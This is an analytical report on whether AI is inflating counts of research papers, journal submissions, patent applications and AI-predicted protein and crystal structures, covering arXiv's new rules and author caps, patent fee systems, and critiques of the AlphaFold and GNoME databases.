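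Particle physics theorists and experimenters share conferences and funding, which makes them useful to compare. The number of theory papers in the first nine months of the year grew 4.3% year on year in 2025 and 21.6% in 2026. Growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Contaldi concludes that AI adds the most papers where people can do the research entirely at a desk. The difference is less clear when paper counts are compared with their trends, because both groups were about 15% above trend, though the experimental trend is noisy.

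In the only survey Contaldi could find, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent, yet paper output grew most in mathematics. He suggests that growth depends on how well AI can do a field's central task, but the mismatch could also be a reason to doubt that AI is the cause. He concedes that an unrelated change in the theoretical fields in early 2026 would produce the same pattern, though he knows of no such change.

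The number of mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and the rest from each author writing more papers and from smaller teams. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. The share of single-author papers also rose in condensed matter physics and in quantitative biology, where the total number of papers fell.

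This reverses the long trend towards more authors per paper. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) traced that trend up to 2024 in 17 million papers. Splitting each paper's credit among its authors corrected well for inflation from longer author lists, but it does not correct for the new kind. Contaldi's figures imply that in mathematics, papers per author rose by about 27% in a year even after splitting credit.

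For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent collected the data, did the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours. He estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

### Submissions to journals

Achim cites company reports that journal submissions also grew in 2025, by about 20% at Elsevier, to more than 4.2 million, and by more than 30% at Springer Nature, to 3.1 million. These totals are less reliable than arXiv's as a count of papers, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, which counts it again. If journals reject more papers, submissions can rise without anyone writing an extra one.

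*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues of 6,957 first submissions to the management journal Organization Science between 2021 and 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT. A commercial detector rated a shrinking number of manuscripts as free or nearly free of AI text, so the number of AI-assisted manuscripts grew by more than total submissions did. By February 2026 most submissions contained some AI writing, according to passages from the study quoted in the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026). Many of these authors had presumably written unaided before and would have submitted anyway, so only some of the AI-assisted manuscripts can be extra submissions due to AI. A change in the journal's reputation may also have affected submissions, and a study of one journal cannot rule that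 out.

Gartenberg and colleagues found that manuscripts with more AI text were harder to read. This may explain the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found, since complex prose in an AI-assisted paper may simply be a sign that the author left more of the work to AI.

Editors turned away many of the extra manuscripts. Lawford (2026) notes in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that manuscripts with a lot of AI text were much more likely to be rejected before reaching reviewers. Submissions and publications can move in opposite directions for a long time. Lawford cites a study of leading economics journals, where submissions rose substantially between 1990 and 2012 although the number of published articles had been falling since the late 1970s. Published papers are therefore the better journal figure for measuring output, though they are likely to understate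 how much people are writing.

### Where the extra papers come from

The same increase could consist of four kinds of paper, and each would mean something different for progress.

| Kind of extra paper | Would the finding exist without AI? | What it adds to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | There is no finding | Nothing, and it may mislead |
| Thin or duplicate | Yes, usually in another paper | Very little |
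| Honest work, written up faster | Yes, but later or for fewer readers | Earlier and wider use |
| Extra research | No | Depends on whether it holds up |

Nobody has measured the shares. The available evidence only limits them.

Fraud has become very easy. Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI writing tool to write up an experiment he had never performed. It took 54 seconds, according to a report that *Flooded Zones Part 1* quotes. The ease of faking a paper doesn't show how common fraud is, and a careful fake looks like any other paper. In mathematics, the data suggest that mass submission by a few people is not the main cause of the growth. The number of authors with more than five papers in a month rose from 3 to 53, but their papers account for a minority of the increase.

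Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gives a different account. He told Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Both accounts can be true, because Contaldi counted papers that arXiv posted, while moderators also see the ones they reject.

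**Thin and duplicate papers** are easier to find, because researchers can compare them with other papers. The clearest case is the formulaic papers based on the NHANES health survey. Wang and colleagues report that in 2026 Maupin and colleagues examined 3,465 of these papers on selected pairs of factors and outcomes and identified 411, or about 12%, as effectively redundant. Maupin and colleagues also used AI to produce three versions of the same study in about two hours each, and the wording differed enough to stay below the warning level of plagiarism software. Editors who rely on that software will therefore miss many duplicates. The 12% figure covers only one well-studied area of medicine.

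Survey papers in computer science, which summarise other people's work, show something similar. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) found more than five surveys of one new software standard within about a month. In a sample of ten recent surveys on a machine-learning topic, any two shared 60% to 70% of their references. This overlap is at most suggestive of AI use, because human authors covering a small field would also cite many of the same papers.

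The most common use of AI is probably to help honest researchers write faster. *MELD* (2026) ran its AI-text detector on sections of 1.3 million arXiv papers and flagged 4.1% of sections in 2023 and 25.4% in the first seven months of 2026. The wording changed most in conclusions, discussions and accounts of related work, and less in methods and results. This is consistent with authors mostly wanting help with the prose, though the detector does not measure whether the research was sound.

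Scientists who are not native English speakers have the most to gain. They must write in a second language to reach the most widely read journals, which takes time that native speakers can spend on research. Kusumegi and her co-authors used names and institutions to estimate who was likely to be a native speaker. After adopting AI, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more papers on arXiv and 89% more on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries whose names the researchers classed as Caucasian posted 24% more on arXiv and 46% more on SSRN.

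Some of this gap may come from the dating problem. The false gain that Renault and his co-authors describe grows with the share of an author's papers that the detector flags. Authors who use AI to polish their English will have more papers flagged, so the false part of their gain will be larger. The reply re-estimates the average gain but not the gap between groups. Still, the direction of the gap is plausible, because writing takes these authors more effort and AI reduces that effort.

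If the gain is real, part of the rise in papers corrects an old undercount. A chemist in Seoul who used to leave one study in three unwritten, because writing in English took too long, was doing more science than her publication list showed. When she writes up the third study too, her paper count rises by half, though she does no more research than before. There is still some progress, because other scientists can now read the result.

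The reaction to AI may hurt the same authors. If editors fall back on an author's reputation and university, as Kusumegi and colleagues expect, they will favour people who already had an advantage. AI detectors may also do harm, since a 2023 study that Contaldi cites reported that these tools are biased against non-native English writers.

**Extra research** is the kind that would count as progress if it held up. Contaldi's evidence for it is indirect. Chatbots that helped with writing had no visible effect on paper totals outside computer science, while agents that can carry out a whole project did. But a complete project can still be poor. A system called FARS produced 166 complete papers on AI and machine learning. Wang and colleagues report that 140 of them were reviewed, and only 11.4% of those averaged six or higher on a conference-style scale. Their sources were collected up to July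 2026, and newer models may do better. In mathematics, where AI has lately settled famous problems, computers can check at least some of the new work.

In a study of 41 million papers published in Nature in 2026, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that AI-assisted work clustered on fewer topics. If they are right, a field's output could double while the range of questions it covers shrinks.

Other evidence on narrowing is weaker. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen papers overlapped, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before. Topics in computer science had been converging almost steadily since 2015, long before chatbots. Topics in the health and life sciences seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of that effect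 disappeared after 105 standard phrases, such as licensing and funding notices, were removed. The two studies may both be right, because AI-assisted papers could be narrow but still too few to narrow a whole field. Kusumegi and her co-authors also found that researchers who adopted AI cited newer and slightly less famous work, and more books, which is the opposite of crowding around well-known papers. None of these studies covers papers written by the AI agents of 2026.

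### arXiv's response

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year. In October 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. These were the papers that Lin and colleagues had complained about. arXiv described the change as enforcing an existing rule, since moderators had accepted such papers only at their discretion, according to the technology site The Decoder.

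On 21 January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Until then, an email address at a recognised institution had been enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the rule as a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). The rule also makes it harder for honest newcomers who know nobody in their field to submit papers.

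In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text that they plainly have not checked, as 404 Media reported. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or remarks the chatbot left in the text. Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The ban also catches only careless authors, because anyone who deletes the stray remarks and checks the references can still post an empty paper.

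None of these rules stopped the growth, so from 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three in progress at any time. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what is reasonable for authors who use advanced AI. The previous month's 40,363 papers had generated almost 9,000 support requests.

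In October 2026 arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays, and 52% more than in October 2025. The total might have been higher without the author cap.

### What the cap does to the count

Contaldi had predicted that the cap would make little difference. It could only hold back a paper if at least one of its authors appeared on three or more papers that month. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers met that condition, so even perfect enforcement would not have affected the rest.

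Enforcement is also loose, because the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five colleagues who co-write all their papers could post ten a month, while a person who works alone could post two. This gives prolific solo authors a reason to add a co-author, and if many do so, author lists will start to grow again for reasons unrelated to who did the research.

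The count doesn't measure the output of authors at the limit, because arXiv records two papers whether they could have posted three or thirty. As more authors reach the limit, the total depends more on how many people submit and less on how much each of them writes. Monthly totals from before October 2026 are therefore not quite comparable with later ones. Contaldi already thinks that publication counts in the affected fields from after late 2025 are no longer comparable with earlier ones, so anyone who compares researchers over that period has to allow for two breaks.

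The cap may improve the papers behind the count. Lawford models an author who has *M* finished drafts, may submit *K* of them, and can tell which are best. If each draft's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of the submitted papers is:

1 − (*K* + 1) ÷ 2(*M* + 1)

If an author can submit at most two papers and picks the best drafts, the submitted papers' average quality is 0.5 with two drafts, 0.7 with four and 0.93 with twenty. In this model AI makes the count useless in a new way, because the papers get better while their number stays the same.

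The result depends on authors being able to rank their own work, and there is some evidence that they can. Lawford cites a study of a large machine-learning conference in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors were poor at judging their absolute chances. In another survey, the typical author expected a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25%. But overconfidence that applies equally to all of an author's papers doesn't change their ranking, so it does no harm under a cap. The model also assumes that the extra drafts are as good on average as the earlier ones. If AI supplies mostly weak drafts, the gain is smaller, though the best two can't get worse, because the author can ignore the new ones.

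The gain will probably be smaller than the formula implies. Few authors have twenty drafts, and those who do can share them among colleagues or send them to other servers. An author may also submit a weaker paper first because a rival is about to publish similar work, and hold a better one until next month.

Other venues have made similar changes, so the problem is spreading to their counts. Transactions on Machine Learning Research introduced an annual quota in July 2026, after submissions tripled in a year. The Accounting Review allows eight first submissions per author in any two years, and ICLR has announced limits for 2027. California Management Review found that its caps were not enough and began charging a fee in September 2026. A fee changes which authors are counted as well as the number of papers. In Lawford's model, as drafts become more plentiful, the fee needed to keep reviewers'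 workload constant rises until it shuts out the authors most sensitive to cost, while a cap leaves every author the same number of places. Scientists in poorer countries would be among the first excluded, and many of them are the non-native English speakers whose work AI had just made easier to publish.

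## Are patent counts inflating too?

Patent applications have so far grown much more slowly than preprints, which suggests that easily produced AI text is not enough by itself to inflate every count. Patent offices have long charged the kind of fee that journals are only now trying, and they pay examiners to read applications. Applicants filed a record 3.9 million patent applications worldwide in 2025, 6% more than the year before, according to figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN patent and trademark agency, reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). That was the fastest growth in nearly a decade, but only a little above the 4.9% in the previous edition of WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2025).

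International applications, which reserve an inventor's right to seek patents in many countries, rose by only 0.7% in 2025, to 275,900, WIPO announced in March 2026. *Statement of John A. Squires* (Squires, 2026), testimony to Congress by the director of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), reports that the office received 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, about 2% more than in the previous year. By comparison, arXiv's monthly intake of preprints almost doubled over two years.

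This comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the patent data end too early. The US figures run to September 2025 and the WIPO figures to December, which is around when Contaldi found that paper counts broke upward, with the arrival of the new AI agents. Patent offices have not yet published a full year of data from after that break. A USPTO budget document forecast growth of 1.5% for fiscal 2026, but the office made that forecast before the agents arrived.

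Some national figures for 2025 are also odd. Davis (2026), in *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth*, reported that US applications fell by 9%. The most likely explanation is that this count covers published applications, which usually become public 18 months after filing and so reflect earlier years. In Japan, applications rose by 17%, with more than 82,000 in December alone, according to Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026). Japan normally receives about 300,000 a year, or 25,000 a month, so the extra applications in December account for roughly all of its rise and about a quarter of the world's.

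One possible source is the technology investor SoftBank. *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated 'Slopplications'?* (2025), a post on Mark Summerfield's Australian patent blog Patentology, mentions reports that SoftBank was filing about five times as many applications in Japan as second-placed Canon, and that AI was probably a factor. The reports predate the December surge, so they don't establish who filed the 82,000.

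### What an application costs

Patent offices charge applicants fees, and most companies also hire a patent attorney, who often costs much more than the fees. An examiner then looks for prior art, meaning anything already public that shows the invention is not new or would have been obvious, and the applicant has to answer the examiner's objections. In the US, the whole process took 27.9 months on average in February 2026. A patent is valid only where an office has granted it, so an inventor who wants protection in ten countries has to pay most of these costs many times over.

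Patent fees discourage weak applications and also help pay for examination. The US patent office spends no taxpayers' money, its former director Kappos (2026) told Congress in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*. Extra applications therefore bring in money for extra examiners, whereas extra preprints bring arXiv more work but no more money. However, the US office charges less at filing than examination costs and recovers the difference from granted patents, so it would lose money on a wave of applications that never became patents.

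Squires described filers who submit large numbers of applications without paying the fee or intending to pursue a patent. The office still has to process their paperwork. Since the start of fiscal 2025 the USPTO (2026) has terminated over 3,800 applications for breaking its rules. That is well under 1% of the applications it received, and the violations included the use of unauthorised representatives, so the figure is weak evidence about AI.

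AI is reducing drafting costs most quickly. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers for Google and Meta said experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted applications to human ones in blind tests. Summerfield had been much more sceptical in December 2025. He thought AI alone tended to leave out detail that a valid patent needs and that an applicant can't add later without losing the original filing date. But he agreed it was useful to an expert, and companies like Google have experts to direct it.

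### The Australian experiment

In Australia, a provisional patent application avoids nearly all of these costs. The fee is A$100, the patent office doesn't examine the application, and it gives no enforceable right. It fixes a date from which the applicant has 12 months to decide whether to file a full, or standard, application. *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026), from the national patent office, IP Australia, reports 6,867 provisional applications in 2025, up 58.1% from 4,343. Standard applications fell by 0.4% to 30,327, according to Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI and Continued Decline* (2026).

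People filing without an attorney account for the surge. Summerfield found that in the first ten months of the year, self-filed provisionals rose from 993 to 2,563, while those filed through attorneys fell from 2,456 to 2,416. Self-filed provisionals had never before outnumbered attorney-filed ones in records going back to 1995. The year's largest filer of provisionals was a company registered on 12 December. It filed 158 before the end of the month and named one human inventor for all of them.

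Summerfield can think of no other plausible cause for such a jump after years of stability, so he infers that these applicants used AI, though nobody observed them doing so. IP Australia writes more cautiously that the pattern is consistent with AI and other digital tools making it cheaper to search and draft. Summerfield's inference is still a good one, because a general boom in inventing would also have raised the number of applications from attorneys, which barely moved.

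These extra applications probably add little to progress. In a 2017 analysis, Summerfield found that over 90% of self-filed provisionals led to no further action. At that rate, the roughly 2,500 extra provisionals of 2025 would produce about 250 standard applications, less than 1% of Australia's yearly total. IP Australia is more hopeful, and sees provisionals as a cheap way for individuals and small firms to enter the patent system. In 2025, 63% of provisional applicants had never applied for a patent before, compared with about 42% in the previous four years. The 12-month deadlines for filing a standard application fall during 2026, so the share of applicants who meet them will help settle the question.

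Similar surges may have gone unnoticed elsewhere. The US also accepts provisional applications but doesn't publish them, and Summerfield can only guess that other offices are seeing the same surge.

### Patents about AI and patents written by AI

Reports of an AI patent boom are usually about patents on AI. They often count patent families, each of which is the set of applications in different countries for the same invention. By WIPO's count, applicants published more patent families on generative AI in 2024 and 2025 than in the entire preceding decade (Brachmann, *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling*, 2026). Applications concerning AI agents rose by 59% in a year (IFI CLAIMS, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*, 2026).

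These totals include a chatbot patent that an attorney wrote by hand but exclude a bicycle pump patent that AI drafted. Patent offices don't count AI-drafted applications, and applicants have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Courts in most major jurisdictions have held that an AI can't be an inventor, and a patent without a human inventor is invalid. The best-known study to report that AI led to more patents has been withdrawn.

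Patents about AI are also a poor measure of progress in AI, because companies can instead protect their work by keeping it secret or by moving faster than their rivals. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* credits OpenAI, one of the most important AI laboratories, with 35 patent filings as of late 2025. China Southern Power Grid, an electricity company, had 622 generative AI patent families.

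### When the count became the target

From around 2000, local governments in China refunded patent applicants' fees, and some added a bonus when the patent office granted a patent. National plans set targets for the number of patents per 10,000 people, which local officials turned into quotas, and holding patents helped companies qualify for a lower tax rate. Suppose an application costs 1,000 yuan and the subsidy is 1,500. The applicant makes 500 yuan whether or not the invention is any good, so the fee no longer discourages anyone.

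The result was a mass of what China's patent office calls irregular applications, which applicants had copied, fabricated or split to raise the count. The office identified hundreds of thousands of them a year, including more than 800,000 in 2021, and pressed applicants to withdraw them. That year it also told local governments to stop subsidising applications immediately and to end all patent subsidies by 2025. Grants of utility models, which are short-term patents that get a lighter check, fell from about 3.1 million in 2021 to about 2.1 million in 2023. Chinese inventiveness is very unlikely to have fallen by a third in two years, so many of the earlier grants were probably padding.

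AI could undo part of the clean-up because AI drafting, like a subsidy, makes empty applications cheaper to file. China's rules on irregular applications already cover inventions mainly generated at random by computer. In March 2026 the patent office also warned against using AI agents to draft applications.

### Grants, renewals and foreign filings

China still accounts for almost half of the world's applications, but its lead is much smaller among international ones. The table combines Xinhua's totals with WIPO's international figures for 2025.

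| Home country of applicant | All applications | International applications | International per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.9 million | 73,718 | 3.9 |
| United States | 489,766 | 52,617 | 10.7 |
| Japan | 466,301 | 47,922 | 10.3 |
| South Korea | 319,210 | 25,016 | 7.8 |
| Germany | 132,714 | 16,441 | 12.4 |

China files almost four times as many patent applications as the US in total, but 1.4 times as many international ones. The ratio in the last column is only a rough guide to quality, because companies selling mainly within China need fewer foreign patents, and applicants can file abroad without using the international system. Patents on generative AI show a similar pattern. Only about 9% of the 2025 filings covered two or more jurisdictions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), partly because Chinese applicants file mostly at home and partly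 because many portfolios are new.

An international application is more informative because the applicant expects the invention to be worth paying for fees, translations and lawyers in several countries. China's target for 2025 similarly counted only "high-value" patents, and an invention could qualify by having a foreign counterpart or by remaining in force for more than ten years. China's international applications grew by 5.3% in 2025 while those from the US fell by 3.0%, so some of the growth in China's patenting is probably real.

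Renewals are another test of a patent's value, because they cost the owner money. A US patent lapses unless its owner pays a fee 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the grant. An owner who keeps paying presumably expects the patent to earn more than the fee. But the owner may be using the patent to block competitors, and it may have little value to anyone else. The full renewal record also takes more than a decade to accumulate.

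A grant comes sooner, and means that an examiner has found the invention new, not obvious and properly described. It doesn't mean that anyone has built it. The number of grants also depends on how fast examiners work, so a target for reducing the backlog can distort it. The USPTO had about 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025 and wants fewer than 599,000. In April 2026 it announced that first examinations had overtaken new applications within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly a decade, and that it had also exceeded its legal quality targets (USPTO, 2026).

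The Government Accountability Office (2026), which audits for Congress, found in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the backlog had fallen to about 756,000 by August, but that the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11% since January 2025. The patent office now requires examiners to review more applications and gives them less training. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and at that rate the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031. Examiners and others told the auditors that the new demands could lower the quality of examination. If US grants rise in the next few years, the cause could be faster or looser examination rather than more invention.

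None of these harder measures had picked up by the latest count. International applications grew by an average of 0.1% a year from 2020 to 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). The number that applicants took forward to national offices fell by 3.7% in 2024, to 645,100. That fall is weak evidence against an AI speed-up, because applicants usually have 30 months from their first filing to take an application to national offices. The 2024 figure therefore mostly reflects inventions from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Inventors who first filed in December 2025 usually have until mid-2028 to decide.

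### Could machine-written disclosures block later patents?

AI might also lower patent counts. An invention has to be new, so a public description of it from before the filing date can prevent a patent, even if AI wrote the description. Someone could use AI to publish descriptions of millions of possible molecules or devices, and one of them might match what an inventor later develops. The risk matters most for medicines, because a company that can't patent a molecule has little reason to pay for its trials. Quinn (2026) warns in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the economic basis of drug discovery even as it helps find new drugs.

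The law gives inventors some protection, because an earlier description blocks a patent on the same invention only if a skilled reader could have made the invention from it. A bare idea for a device is usually not enough. Patents on molecules are easier to block, since chemists can often work out how to make a molecule from its structure. In the US, examiners may presume that a publication meets this standard until the applicant shows otherwise, and the publication need not contain evidence that the drug works. The inventor could often still patent a particular medical use or formulation, but such patents are narrower and easier for competitors to avoid.

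Publishing random molecules is unlikely to anticipate many of those that companies later try to patent. By a common estimate, there are around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, so a list of a billion covers one in 10^51. An AI system that proposes variations on known drugs for known diseases is far more likely to anticipate companies' inventions, because companies search there too. The Australian provisionals are less of a threat than they appear from their number, because the patent office doesn't publish those that lapse.

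Better search makes the problem worse, because an obscure web page can invalidate a patent only if the examiner finds it. Since July 2025 US examiners have had to use AI search on every application, and Squires told Congress that AI had already led them to put more foreign prior art on record. The concern still rests mostly on legal reasoning about what could happen. If the blocking becomes common, patent grants for new medicines could fall even as AI helps chemists find more medicines.

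## What is a predicted structure, material or drug candidate worth as a count?

Predictions are easier to multiply than papers or patents, because software can add a million entries to a database without anyone paying a fee or answering an examiner. Two of the largest collections of AI predictions, one of proteins and one of crystals, have turned out to differ greatly in value, and their sizes don't explain the difference. To judge such a collection, readers also need to know how many of its entries people have tested, how they chose which to test, and whether anyone outside the project uses the results.

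### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Since 1971, structural biologists have deposited the shapes they work out by experiment in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It reached 250,441 entries in March 2026, according to its governing partnership, wwPDB (2026). RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* records 17,589 new structures released in 2025. Researchers determined most of them by firing X-rays at protein crystals or by imaging frozen proteins with electron microscopes.

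AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Version 6 of its database, which the European institute EMBL-EBI runs with Google DeepMind, contains 241,070,489 predicted structures, according to the *AlphaFold Database release notes*. That is about 960 for every experimental entry. At the 2025 pace, laboratories would need 13,700 years to produce as many structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated 80 years.

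Neither number of years is a good measure of progress in biology. Many entries in the AlphaFold database are near copies of one another from related species, and nobody would have paid to study most of them experimentally. The Protein Data Bank has many entries for the same protein with different drugs attached, because drug designers need those details.

The size of the AlphaFold database also changes for reasons unrelated to prediction. Version 6 has 26 million more structures than version 4, the net result of 66 million additions and 39 million removals. The database follows UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences, and when UniProt retires a sequence, the database removes the predicted structure. Almost a fifth of the version 4 entries were removed this way.

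What makes the collection useful is that AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy. It gives every amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances to neighbouring atoms would match an experimental structure. The usual reading of the scores is:

| pLDDT | What a user can normally rely on |
|---|---|
| Above 90 | The path of the chain, and usually the positions of the side groups |
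| 70 to 90 | The path of the chain |
| 50 to 70 | Little, without other evidence |
| Below 50 | No shape; the stretch may have no fixed shape in nature |

The example protein on the AlphaFold Database website, which may shield the malaria parasite from the immune system, has an average confidence score of 85.57, but many proteins score lower. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70 and 36% scored above 90. So a biologist who needs the shape around a particular human amino acid has a somewhat better than even chance of getting a usable prediction.

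pLDDT measures only local confidence, so every part of a protein can score well even when AlphaFold places two halves of it at the wrong angle to each other. A second score, the predicted aligned error, is meant to reveal such misplacements. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions directly with X-ray data. Many matched remarkably closely, but some differed in overall shape or local detail even where confidence was very high. The researchers recommend treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. AlphaFold's standard predictions also leave out drugs and other small molecules that bind to the protein, and they show only one shape, though many proteins switch between several.

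Predicting how proteins fit together is harder. In March 2026 the database's operators added 1.7 million predicted complexes that met their thresholds for high confidence, and released another 18 million lower-confidence ones separately. They could have announced 1.7 million new structures or almost 20 million, depending on the threshold.

Uptake by other laboratories is the best evidence that the AlphaFold database is worth something. Its operators report over 3.4 million users in 190 countries, but a user may be a student who looked once. How researchers use the predictions is better evidence. Crystallographers routinely use a predicted shape as the starting model for interpreting their X-ray measurements, and a badly wrong model would not fit them. AlphaFold also came first by a wide margin in a prediction contest whose organisers held back the experimental answers. So although experimenters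 have checked only a tiny share of the 241 million structures, users have a fair idea of how often the rest are right, and for which parts.

### GNoME and the 800 years

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced a similar collection for crystals, the solids used in batteries, computer chips and solar panels. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, called GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration). GNoME generated over a billion candidates by altering known crystals or starting from chemical formulas. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy and kept the promising ones. A slower physics calculation, density functional theory, then checked those, and its results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed the check. The check was itself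 a calculation, so the 80% does not measure success in a laboratory.

To count as stable, a compound must have lower energy than any mixture of other known compounds made from the same atoms. Stable compounds lie on a surface of lowest energies called the convex hull. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained on the hull once Merchant and colleagues also compared the new structures with one another. By the project's own calculation, about five in six would be unstable. Some of these might still be possible to make. Diamond, for example, lies slightly above the hull and lasts indefinitely.

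The company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), called the 2.2 million crystals "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". It gives no calculation for this figure, but it mentions that computational methods had found 28,000 new materials in the previous decade. At that rate of 2,800 a year, finding 2.2 million would take about 786 years.

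If that is where the figure came from, it compares unlike things. The 28,000 are the 48,000 stable crystals minus the 20,000 found by experiment, so they were still stable when compared with competing materials on a common hull. The comparable GNoME figure is 381,000, which gives 136 years. Those would also be years of computer prediction at the pace of the 2010s, without laboratory work.

Merchant and colleagues did have some laboratory evidence. They built GNoME from databases as they stood in March 2021, and other researchers later made 736 crystals that matched structures GNoME had found independently. This is good evidence that GNoME's list contains real compounds, because the experimenters were not following it. The 736 are 0.2% of the 381,000, but that is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make the other 99.8% and nobody recorded how often a laboratory attempted a GNoME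 structure and failed.

### Are the crystals new, possible and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two experienced materials chemists, examined the list by hand and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. About 18,000 of the 384,870 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up 11% of the list. One proposed compound, of terbium, samarium and 30 fluorine atoms, breaks the ordinary rules of chemical bonding and contains loose fluorine molecules.

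Their main objection is that the predictions assume an order that real crystals often lack. Terbium and samarium are so alike chemically that in a real crystal they would mix at random over the same positions. The physics calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero, so it can produce an arrangement with each element in its own place, which is then counted as a new compound. At furnace temperatures, random mixing is more stable, so a chemist would often get a disordered version of something already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of known crystals.

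Artificial order makes crystals less symmetrical, so the problem is visible in the GNoME list as a whole, even without experiments. The list's four most common symmetry types, which cover about a third of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in known crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of known crystals.

Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about three-quarters of the list had such relatives, all ten would have one less than 5% of the time. They acknowledge that a known structure with new elements in it can still be a new and valuable compound, and write that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring known compounds, so a list ten times longer ought to help. They also found many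 of the proposed compositions credible.

GNoME's announcement highlighted 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions, a property that solid-state batteries need. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that many contain elements, such as tellurium and iodine, that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage. They would call an entry a proposed compound, not a material, until someone measures a useful property.

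A 2025 feature in Nature described a model that Johannes Margraf, a chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues had trained on experimentally measured crystals. The model predicted that 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in reality. That would leave 60,000 to 75,000 in the form listed, still several times the 20,000 stable crystals known from experiment. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper, accepted that many would probably be disordered and described the list as a signpost for further work. A DeepMind spokesperson pointed to the more than 700 crystals that had by then been made independently, and to several new caesium compounds that chemists had made with GNoME's guidance.

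### The A-Lab and what counts as a success

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported a faster way to test predictions. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the pattern expected from the target, decides whether the synthesis worked, and changes the recipe if it did not. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, and that some human help raised the total to 43.

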